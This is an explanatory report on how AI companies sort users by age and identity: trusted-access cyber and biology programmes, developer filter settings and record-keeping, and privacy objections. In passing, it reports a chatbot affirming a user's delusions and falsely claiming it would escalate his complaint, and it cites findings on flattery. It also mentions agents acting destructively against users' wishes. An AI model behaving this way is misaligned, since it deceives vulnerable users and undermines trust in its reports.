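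Legally required age checks do less for a lonely teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Conversations with an AI might both comfort that teenager and deepen the isolation, and the evidence is too thin to show which effect is more common. A parental consent rule could be especially hard on teenagers whose problem is with their parents, because they would need their parents' permission to talk about it.

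## The case for giving vetted researchers fewer refusals

If a chatbot refuses to help a security engineer test a bank's login page, proof of age won't solve the problem, because most people who would misuse that help are also adults. Trusted access programmes are meant for people like this engineer.

The argument for giving vetted researchers fewer refusals is that legitimate research can involve the same work as an attack. To get a flaw fixed, an engineer often has to prove that someone could exploit it, and the proof can be the same code that an attacker would write. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Another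 example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore pass off a dangerous task as ordinary research.

A company that sees only the text of a request has to set the same limit for honest and malicious users. If it also knows who is asking, it can better judge whether that person is likely to mean harm. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 people who ask for a certain kind of help means harm, and vetting admits 90 per cent of the honest applicants but only 10 per cent of the malicious ones. About one in 9,000 of the people admitted would then mean harm, a ninth of the original share, but the vetting would also turn away a tenth of the honest applicants.

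Whether one in 9,000 is safe enough depends on what that one person could do. It probably is safe enough for a batch of phishing emails, because the damage is limited and honest users gain a lot. It may not be for help with a pandemic pathogen. The argument therefore supports several tiers, with stricter vetting for more dangerous help, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built their programmes this way. The argument also assumes that vetting separates honest users from dishonest ones, which has to be tested against evidence.

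### From structured access to a head start for defenders

The idea is older than the programmes. In *Structured access*, published in 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a middle course between publishing an AI model and keeping it secret, in which developers keep the model on their own computers and let people use it remotely. The developer can then restrict dangerous uses and change the restrictions later, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. It can also give some people more access than others.

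Later proposals used this control to favour defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommended "differential access", which would give cyber defenders earlier or fuller access to AI capabilities than others. It suggested promoting wide access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones and denying almost everyone the most dangerous ones by default.

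Rival or open-weight models will probably soon match today's strongest model, and attackers will use them. Giving defenders access first lets them find and fix software flaws in the meantime. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, including people who never applied for trusted access.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, begun in April 2026, let selected firms use Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released, to prepare their defences. OpenAI likewise argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare".

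A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. OpenAI reported in August that one of its security models had found two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that Google had issued a fix. The same model had found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain greater control of a computer. OpenAI was still working with partners and developers to get those disclosed and repaired. Until the repairs reach users, anyone who stole the list could exploit the flaws.

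### How OpenAI's cyber programme grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a small number of organisations got more permissive models. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Persona processed a photograph of a government identity document for the check, as it does for ChatGPT's age checks. For those who passed, OpenAI's safeguards interrupted security work less often, which the company called "reduced friction".

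In April OpenAI added tiers to the programme and announced that it would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Members willing to provide further proof that they were defenders could apply for the higher tiers. The highest tier came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse software without its source code, which helps when the software may be malicious. Its first users were vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A limited preview of a successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, followed in May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

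OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) starts from the premise that defenders of all kinds should get advanced capabilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI also said in April that it did not think it was practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted clear, objective criteria, and checks that it could automate over time.

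On 10 August OpenAI introduced two new tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as responding to a break-in, studying malicious software or checking that a repair works. Its members use OpenAI's general models, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguard classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes attacking systems to test them. Its members use models that OpenAI has trained specially for security, the newest of which in August was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

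Applicants to either tier must verify their identity and make legal attestations, formal statements that OpenAI can hold them to. After approval, OpenAI monitors them and restricts what they may use the access for. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device needed to log in. Without this requirement, a criminal who stole a vetted researcher's password would also get the researcher's access.

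Vetting users does not remove every danger. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, meaning that an AI agent might do something destructive that its user never wanted, even if that user is honest. OpenAI therefore advises members to run agents in isolated environments and specify which systems the agents may access. It also encourages members to turn on an automatic review that can block risky actions.

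### Why the top tier needed its own model

OpenAI measured how often its models comply with advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

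The small rise from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent is the most informative result. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers, so the rate should have risen sharply if they had been blocking these requests. It rose only slightly because GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals were still in place. OpenAI had to train another model to give Red members what they wanted.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's protection for stored passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without the classifiers, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber means that vetted researchers using a model built for them could still expect refusals on more than two in five requests of this kind, and OpenAI says security researchers complained about this.

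These figures are a poor measure of Daybreak Blue's value because the test consists of advanced requests. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for more routine work, and it published no completion rate for that work. A high completion rate also doesn't mean greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks in one test, but it did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. On a harder test of building attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue did best within the standard number of steps.

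Much of the dangerous skill is therefore already in the general model, and Red members mainly gain fewer refusals. Vetting for Red is very important because a model that completes 95 per cent of such requests does little to stop a malicious member. OpenAI also depends on trained refusals to stop ordinary customers, whom it has not vetted for security work, from using the same skill.

### Stricter terms for newer models

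OpenAI has tightened access as its general models have improved. As of late 2026, Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the more capable GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, they get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue makes no difference and the user needs Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red.

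In August OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either tier. It has since closed Red to individual applicants, although a few people have access as exceptions. An independent researcher can therefore pass the identity check and still get ordinary refusals from OpenAI's newest general models. A reasonable argument for this is that an organisation has more to lose than a lone user and can supervise its staff. But it fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in April about not deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

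The selection also involves more judgement than "clear, objective criteria" suggests. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours well-known applicants, though buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A small testing firm that OpenAI rejects may lose customers to an approved competitor, even if its own testers are better.

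After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to switch it on for a request. The ordinary limits apply the rest of the time, which reduces the chance that a vetted employee, or someone else at their unlocked laptop, will use the permissive setting for other purposes.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

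Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work, except everyday jobs such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws. For six months the company made exceptions in two ways. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals a single tier of looser access to less powerful models. Anthropic said in August that it would expand the verification programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and relaunched it on 6 October with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table gives the terms from the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

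| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised attacks to test a system, and building the tools for them | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
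| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews were running late | None |

To apply for Defense Access, individuals show a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describe the work. Organisations supply their registration details rather than relying only on one person's papers. Applicants also attest to basic security measures, including two-step login. A two-day target leaves little time for investigation, so this tier depends heavily on identity and on what applicants say about themselves.

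Red Team Access requires external evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and proof of recent work. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This requirement comes closest to what distinguishes a tester from a criminal intruder, who may have the same skills and tools. Every organisation in this tier must also attest that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use.

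The model may still refuse approved users' requests, and the classifiers may still block them, because Anthropic is still adjusting both. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier. The programme loosens only the limits on security work, so a verified tester who asks about biological viruses gets the same answer as anyone else.

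Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in depth and "in collaboration with the US government". Even an applicant that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. The government had already influenced who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

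Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use, so the firms that got access first also get the highest permanent tier. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Until then, a European bank network that wants this access to test its own defences depends partly on a US government decision.

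An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed five reasons the company might reject an organisation. Anthropic might reject one whose main business was not defensive work, whose identity it could not confirm, or which did not meet the requirements for the tier it wanted. It might also reject one that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, which Anthropic treats with more caution, or one whose legal environment made it likely that someone would divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share them. Anthropic later removed the list from the guide.

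Concerns about compulsion and customers apply even to honest applicants. A government could force an honest security firm to hand over what it learns, or a client could turn the firm's defensive tool into a weapon, and a passport check would not reveal either risk. Anthropic's caution about government customers is not a ban, since the current guide includes instructions for a government's own testing team to apply for Red Team Access.

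### Biology, where a head start is worth less

Early access protects the public less in biology than in computing, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, while a vaccine against a new biological danger may take years to develop, test and distribute. The case for giving vetted biologists fewer refusals therefore depends more on the medicines they might develop. The possible harm is also greater in biology. Anthropic's tests indicated that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious user significant help, not available elsewhere, towards a biological weapon.

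Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model from the same family as Mythos, in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier detected a biology question, the system passed it to an older, less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from researchers, which was understandable since the company had advertised the model for drug discovery. Anthropic says it expected the frustration. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would also have delayed access for users with no interest in biology.

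On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use material. In Anthropic's tests, the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology conversations to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

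Most of that improvement went to people who should never have been blocked, such as students, doctors and patients asking about lab results. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. TNW's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that the change came around the time scientists used AI to design working viruses.

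The rewrite shows how far a company can reduce refusals without knowing who its users are. A better classifier can learn from the text that a question about a blood test is harmless, but it can't distinguish a vaccine developer from a would-be poisoner when both would word a virology protocol identically. Improving the classifier reduces the number of people who need vetting, but those who still need it are the professionals who would find the model most useful.

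Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Biology Research. As in security, both companies have concluded that they can't serve professional researchers well with the limits they set for the public.

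Google's nearest equivalents are looser arrangements from 2025. It offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. It also let chosen research groups act as "trusted testers" of its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. These schemes let selected users try new products but did not give vetted users of Google's ordinary models a way to get fewer refusals.

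## Enterprise and developer accounts: limits set by contract

Trusted access programmes vet the people who will use the model. An application built on another company's model may have thousands of users whom the model company has never dealt with. The model company can instead sign a contract with the business that runs the application, give that business wider settings and hold it responsible for what its users do.

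The case for this arrangement is that a business has an address and a reputation to protect. A person banned for misuse may be able to open another account with a new email address, but a business that loses access also loses the service its product runs on. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), customers who break or get around its rules may lose access. A business also tends to know more about its users than the model company does. A hospital, for example, knows that the people asking its software about fatal doses are its nurses. OpenAI made a similar point about teenagers in March 2026, saying developers were best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

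The threat of losing access works only if the model company can detect when a customer breaks the rules. The contract also binds the business but not the people who use the model through it, who may be careless or malicious even if the business is careful.

### What a developer can change

Developers cannot override the Model Spec's root and system rules, which OpenAI calls hard rules. These include the protections for users under 18. The other rules are defaults, which reflect what people probably want when they haven't said. Developers can change the tone, length and format of answers, and the model also infers some of these preferences from context. Defaults on truthfulness and objectivity change only with an explicit instruction, so that the model does not depart from them unnoticed.

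Anthropic calls those who build on its Claude models "operators". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators loosen some defaults, for example by allowing depictions of violence in a fiction app, and tighten others, for example by confining the model to one subject. Operators can also pass permissions on to their users, but never more than they have themselves. Operators cannot remove some prohibitions, such as the one on sexual material involving children.

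These rules govern the model's own behaviour. Cloud companies add safeguard classifiers, which customers can adjust separately. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, screens requests and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rates the severity of what it finds as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks content rated medium or high. As of December 2025, any customer could tighten the filter to block low-severity content too, or loosen it to block only high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

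Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, partly or completely. Only "managed customers", broadly those with a Microsoft account team, could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers at the time. A start-up without that status could not apply, even if it had a good reason to turn off the violence filter. Even with the filter off, the model can still refuse requests because of its training.

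Google's developer interface for its Gemini models has similar settings for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In 2025 developers could turn these filters off themselves, but protections against material that endangers children stayed on. Google's filters block content based on how likely it is to be harmful, while Microsoft's block it based on how severe the harm would be, so the same "block only high" setting can let different material through on the two services.

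### How OpenAI verifies developer organisations

A contract does little to limit a customer who signs it under a false name. In 2025 OpenAI introduced ID checks on developer organisations, which protect its own business as well as the public. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* reports that the checks are meant to prevent misuse and deter theft of intellectual property, and that OpenAI had earlier investigated a group linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek over data extraction.

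As of October 2026, OpenAI may require a business check, an identity check or both before an organisation can use certain models or features. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the business check can cover the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number and intended use, and OpenAI may compare the answers with official records. The identity check requires a person to show a physical government ID and possibly take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new company name.

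This establishes whom OpenAI can hold responsible, but not how old the organisation's users are or whether the organisation can control them.

### A fiction app that wants explicit scenes

A small company that wants adults to be able to write explicit love scenes with its fiction-writing app may have trouble finding a model. OpenAI's rule against erotica is a system rule, so the company can't lift it by telling the model that all its users are adults.

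A model company that refuses a developer's request may lose the customer to a more permissive competitor, and some apps do compare models' content limits. Novelcrafter's *NSFW Model Testing Details* shows how far various models will go with mature material in that writing app. For one category of content, GPT-5.5 received the rating "Uncensored" at both the low and medium levels, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.1 received "Avoidance" at both.

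If the company finds a supplier that permits explicit scenes for adults, the app has to check ages, because it holds the users' accounts and the supplier does not. It might use an outside firm for the check and keep only a note that the user is over 18. Whenever that user asks for a scene, the app adds an instruction that allows explicit writing. For everyone else, it adds an instruction to end the scene before any sex begins. On Microsoft's service, the app could also choose the filter for each text request, so that a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old use the same model with different filters.

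The supplier sees the request, the app's instructions and the answer, but not the age check, so it has to rely on the app operator's assurance that the user is an adult. The text may still contain clues to the user's age. If the user appears to be a minor, Anthropic allows Claude to withhold violent fiction that an operator has permitted.

Developers can also help the supplier trace misuse to a single user. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks them to send a "safety identifier" with supported requests. This is a fixed string of characters that stands for one user. The developer makes it by hashing an email address or username (scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse). OpenAI can then see, for example, that the same person sent 20 suspicious requests without learning the person's name. However, anyone who already has the email address and knows the method can produce the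 same string and link it to the user. The identifier does not indicate the user's age.

A 15-year-old might get through the app's check with a parent's document. Under terms like OpenAI's, the developer is responsible for keeping users' conduct within the law. The supplier could cut off the whole app, including its honest adult users. OpenAI presents safety identifiers partly as a way to avoid this, because the developer can find and ban the one account.

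The contract only divides responsibility between the two businesses. The teenager's parents never signed it, and they may sue either company or both. If the app's maker is a two-person firm with no money, its promise to answer for its users is worth little. Legislators can also impose duties on the app's operator that no contract can remove.

OpenAI's guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate for a developer's age check. A supplier that relies on an app's untested age check may shift blame to the developer without making minors safer. Suppliers could reasonably require test results before unlocking explicit content, as they require evidence of security work before unlocking cyber tools.

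### Monitoring when the customer wants no records

Many large customers want zero data retention, a contract term under which the AI company keeps no record of their requests or the AI's answers. A law firm has good reason to ask for this, because if the AI company holds a copy of a client's confidential papers, a thief could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over.

A filter that checks each request as it arrives can work under zero data retention. Microsoft's filter works without storing requests or answers, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*, and Microsoft monitors for misuse separately. But some misuse is visible only over time. An attacker can split a break-in into 50 small programming tasks, each harmless alone, and recognising the pattern requires access to the earlier tasks.

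Records also matter when a filter fails. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes an error notice that the developer's software can detect. If neither Microsoft nor the developer kept the text, nobody could later check what went through unfiltered.

Anthropic therefore requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program, though there have been exceptions from the start. As of October 2026, organisations that already had an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models could use the programme with zero data retention. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, only exempt organisations could join, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated warnings, which the programme normally requires. This meant that the only Bedrock customers who could get the looser safeguards were those whose use Anthropic could examine least.

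Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. This would address the law firm's concern about a supplier holding copies. How well it helps catch misuse will depend on whether a suspected customer could delete the records or refuse to show them.

OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention. According to OpenAI, a project that has zero data retention must also set up a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies thus let some customers use their most permissive models without ordinary record-keeping, but neither grants this merely because a customer asks for fewer refusals.

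### When permission reaches a customer's customers

Under Daybreak, OpenAI allows approved organisations to use the model only internally. They may not resell it, build it into a product or let outsiders reach it. Without these limits, a vetted security firm could connect the model to a public website and open it to any paying customer, including people OpenAI would have rejected. OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

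Anthropic instead sorts offerings into three categories by how much control the outsider would have over the model. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use the model to work on a customer's systems, and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a report or repaired code. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model, such as a scanner they start with a button, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Every other customer product is unconstrained, including any that lets customers type their own instructions or read the model's answers as written.

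The order makes sense because each step gives the customer more influence. A malicious customer of a managed service would have to persuade a member of staff to help with an attack. A customer with a scanner could point it at somebody else's system, so the firm has to check who owns the target. A customer with an unconstrained product can ask for the attack directly.

In October 2026 Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. For both kinds of product, firms could only register their interest. To apply, a firm must already belong to the programme and submit a separate application for each service. It must explain who operates the model and what customers receive, confirm six security commitments, and name a company officer who signs off on the application.

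Anthropic has one other way to keep permission from spreading to people it hasn't approved, which is to vet them individually. A programmer who uses Claude through another company's coding tool can apply to Anthropic directly by following a link from the tool, if the tool supports this. The approval then covers only that programmer. This route is not available for the highest tier.

These categories were written for security work, but they also help with the fiction app. A publisher whose staff use a model to draft a novel runs something like a managed service, in which an editor reads each scene before any reader does. The writing app is an unconstrained product because its users type what they like and see the result at once, as do users of most consumer chatbots built on another company's model. A contract with the business gives the model company the least control over these products,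 so the products depend most on their own age checks and on limits the developer can't change.

### Does this favour large firms?

A novelist working alone may need the same scene as a publisher, and an independent security tester may need the same tool as a bank. Critics can fairly object that limits set by contract give the publisher and the bank a better chance of getting what they need.

The objection is weaker for many settings because an individual can open a developer account, write the instructions and become the only user of the resulting application. Microsoft's ordinary severity settings, for example, were available to all customers, regardless of size. A novelist who sets up an application this way has no other users whose ages need checking, so the main reason for requiring a large, accountable business no longer applies. However, the novelist needs some technical skill and still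 can't change a hard rule.

The objection is much stronger where a company has to approve the customer. Microsoft's closed list of managed customers kept out newcomers regardless of their merits. Identity checks can also lock out individuals. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, an August 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complains of being refused after passing the document check, with no reason given and no second attempt allowed. Another developer, posting as ryanlldridge, had sent a screenshot instead of a photograph of the physical document, and then found that their organisation could not try again.

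Two forum posts can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's published rules make such cases likely. OpenAI staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about a decision, and customers can retry or appeal only in some cases. But customers who fail keep the access they already had.

An organisation can supervise its staff and pay for damage, but a large one also has more employees who might misuse the access and more customers to whom it might leak. A model company may also hesitate to cut off a client that pays it millions. The customer's control over who uses the model matters most, and a lone tester with a hardware key may have more of it than a firm with 5,000 staff. Model companies could judge applicants on that control, tell those they refuse why, and let them correct honest mistakes.

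## The case against sorting users by age or identity

Age checks, vetting and customer contracts are based on the idea that a company should know something about a user before it decides what the model may say. Digital rights groups reject this because they want people to be able to use a chatbot without identifying themselves, and they fear that checks will take away access that adults have now. Other critics reject it because they think adults already have too little protection, and they ask why a company that can make a safer chatbot would offer it only to teenagers.

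### Questions people ask in private

People take private problems to chatbots. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among adult users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. The document classifies about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

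Suppose a woman wants to know whether her husband's behaviour amounts to abuse. On a service with no age check, she can ask from an account opened with a spare email address, or sometimes without an account. If she has to upload a driving licence first, she must trust that nobody will ever connect it with her question. Even honest companies can lose data, and the Cato Institute (2026) cites a breach that exposed the identity documents of 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord. Someone who asks about abortion where it is illegal, or about a banned political party, may worry more that a court will order the company to hand over its records than that someone will steal them.

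Even a perfectly secure check can do this damage, because the woman decides whether to ask based on what she believes about the check. An essay from RealClearWire (2026) argues that many people who must disclose their identity will "think twice before asking sensitive questions". It is hard to tell how many, since unasked questions leave no record. The closest evidence again comes from pornography. Tech Policy Press reports that some users hid their location with VPNs after American states brought in age checks. People clearly avoid checks, but this evidence doesn't distinguish embarrassed adults from minors.

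The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has written the most about chatbots and opposes all forms of age verification (EFF, 2026). Fight for the Future (2026), which leads a coalition of over 90 human rights, reproductive justice and LGBTQ organisations, warns of "the death of online anonymity". The ACLU, the largest American civil liberties group, similarly opposes broader online-safety bills, which it says could censor useful information about sex education and suicide prevention.

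Much of this writing is about the GUARD Act, the Senate bill that would bar minors from AI companions. In April 2026 EFF objected that the bill would make companies verify every user's age, and keep verifying it, for almost any tool that generates its own text, possibly including a homework helper or a shop's customer service chat. By May, lawmakers had narrowed the bill to AI companions but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF expects fines of that size to make small developers shut out young users altogether. In an example EFF gives, a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child would still face the age check.

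A law can also lead to age checks without requiring them. The CHATBOT Act, another Senate bill, explicitly does not require age verification. But it gives companies duties whenever they have reason to believe that a user is a minor, so, as EFF points out, a company could be liable without actually knowing the user's age. A cautious company would therefore ask for proof of age. Any duty that companies owe only to minors creates the same pressure.

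The anonymity argument is strongest against laws that require checks on everyone. By contrast, as of late 2026, OpenAI asks for proof of age only from users who dispute its age prediction, so most adults don't have to provide any. But prediction requires the company to analyse how people use their accounts, and EFF objects that guessing ages inevitably produces mistakes.

The argument is much weaker against trusted access. A security engineer who shows a passport gets extra access, and one who refuses can still use the ordinary chatbot. This is fair as long as the ordinary chatbot remains useful. When Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, patients with questions about lab results were affected too. If vetting had been the only remedy the company offered, those patients would have had to identify themselves to get an ordinary answer.

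### Adults who can't or won't show a document

According to EFF, millions of Americans have no current government ID, no account at a major bank or no stable access to digital identity systems. Others have an ID with an old address, and a system that compares the ID with other records might reject it, even though the address is irrelevant to the person's age.

A selfie check helps adults who have no documents, unless they look underage. It doesn't help someone who refuses to be identified, and may leave them worse off, because a face is harder to change than a password. The narrowed GUARD Act would also accept financial records, or a phone or app store account whose owner has already proved their age. EFF replies that all these methods still link back to a real person.

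These adults lose less if minors get a restricted version instead of a ban. The adults can then still ask about an illness or a violent partner, unless the company restricts those subjects. A company could therefore reduce the harm considerably by keeping health, abuse and politics open to everyone.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American technology think tank, would ask parents to identify children and require nothing of other adults. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag" that a parent switches on when setting up a child's phone or computer. The device then signals to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content for flagged users, but nobody would have to upload a document.

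The flag still sorts users by age, and Ambrose has no objection to that. The report even treats OpenAI's age prediction as an industry practice to build on. It opposes only making all adults prove their age, so its position is more moderate than EFF's. The flag's weakness is that it is optional, so it wouldn't protect a child whose parents have never heard of it, or a teenager with a second-hand phone.

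### One protective standard for everyone

Elgan asks why the features OpenAI removed for teenagers are acceptable for adults. In October 2025, the company published a definition of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and an estimate of how many users showed it. Ten months later, it released its more cautious configuration for teenagers only. Elgan also cites a study by OpenAI and MIT in which people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on AI and less sociable. The study doesn't show which came first, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but nothing in it suggests that the problem is limited to people under 18.

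Many adults appear to be at risk, based on OpenAI's own figures. In October 2025 the company estimated that in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users might be experiencing an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent were discussing suicide. According to Biometric Update, this meant about half a million people in the first group and more than a million in the second. The figures are over a year old, cover all ages and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Still, most of these people were presumably adults, so a teen version would not have applied to them.

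Allan Brooks is an adult whose case is unusually well documented. For nearly a month, beginning in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes other users whose delusions the chatbot affirmed. In the early death cases involving ChatGPT where the ages are known, most of the dead were adults.

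Elgan is too quick, though, to accuse OpenAI of withholding a fix from adults. He concedes that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and that the teen version is only slightly stricter about them. OpenAI also may not have a fix that works. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for minors because several of its protections failed in tests.

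The two groups of critics disagree most openly about flattery. Ambrose cites a study in Science which found that people prefer models that tell them what they want to hear, even when the advice is bad. Ambrose takes this as a reason not to ban flattery, since it is part of why people use chatbots. But the finding is at least as good a reason to restrain flattery, because if people prefer bad advice when it comes with praise, they can't easily protect themselves by choosing a better chatbot.

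A single standard gives everyone the same protection, so nobody needs to prove their age. This is a big advantage for people who value anonymity. EFF similarly argues that a data privacy law must protect everyone, not just minors.

That advantage disappears once adults can switch a protection off, because either minors can switch it off too or the company has to find out who is an adult. A single standard therefore suits limits that nobody needs to lift, such as a rule that a chatbot may not suggest it loves the user. People who also want a single standard for erotica and gore have to say whether they would deny this material to adults or let children see it.

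### Limits that depend on the conversation

Both groups could accept a system that responds to what happens in a conversation, whoever the user is. If someone describes a plan to die, the chatbot can stop discussing methods and suggest a helpline without knowing the person's age or requiring an account. EFF wants "better safeguards" and action against companies that behave badly, instead of checks on everyone. Ambrose supports laws like California's that require chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. New York has a similar rule for companion chatbots, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group that objects to such mandates.

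OpenAI announced more limits of this kind on 30 October 2026, which it said would start within weeks. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat with a user of any age who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

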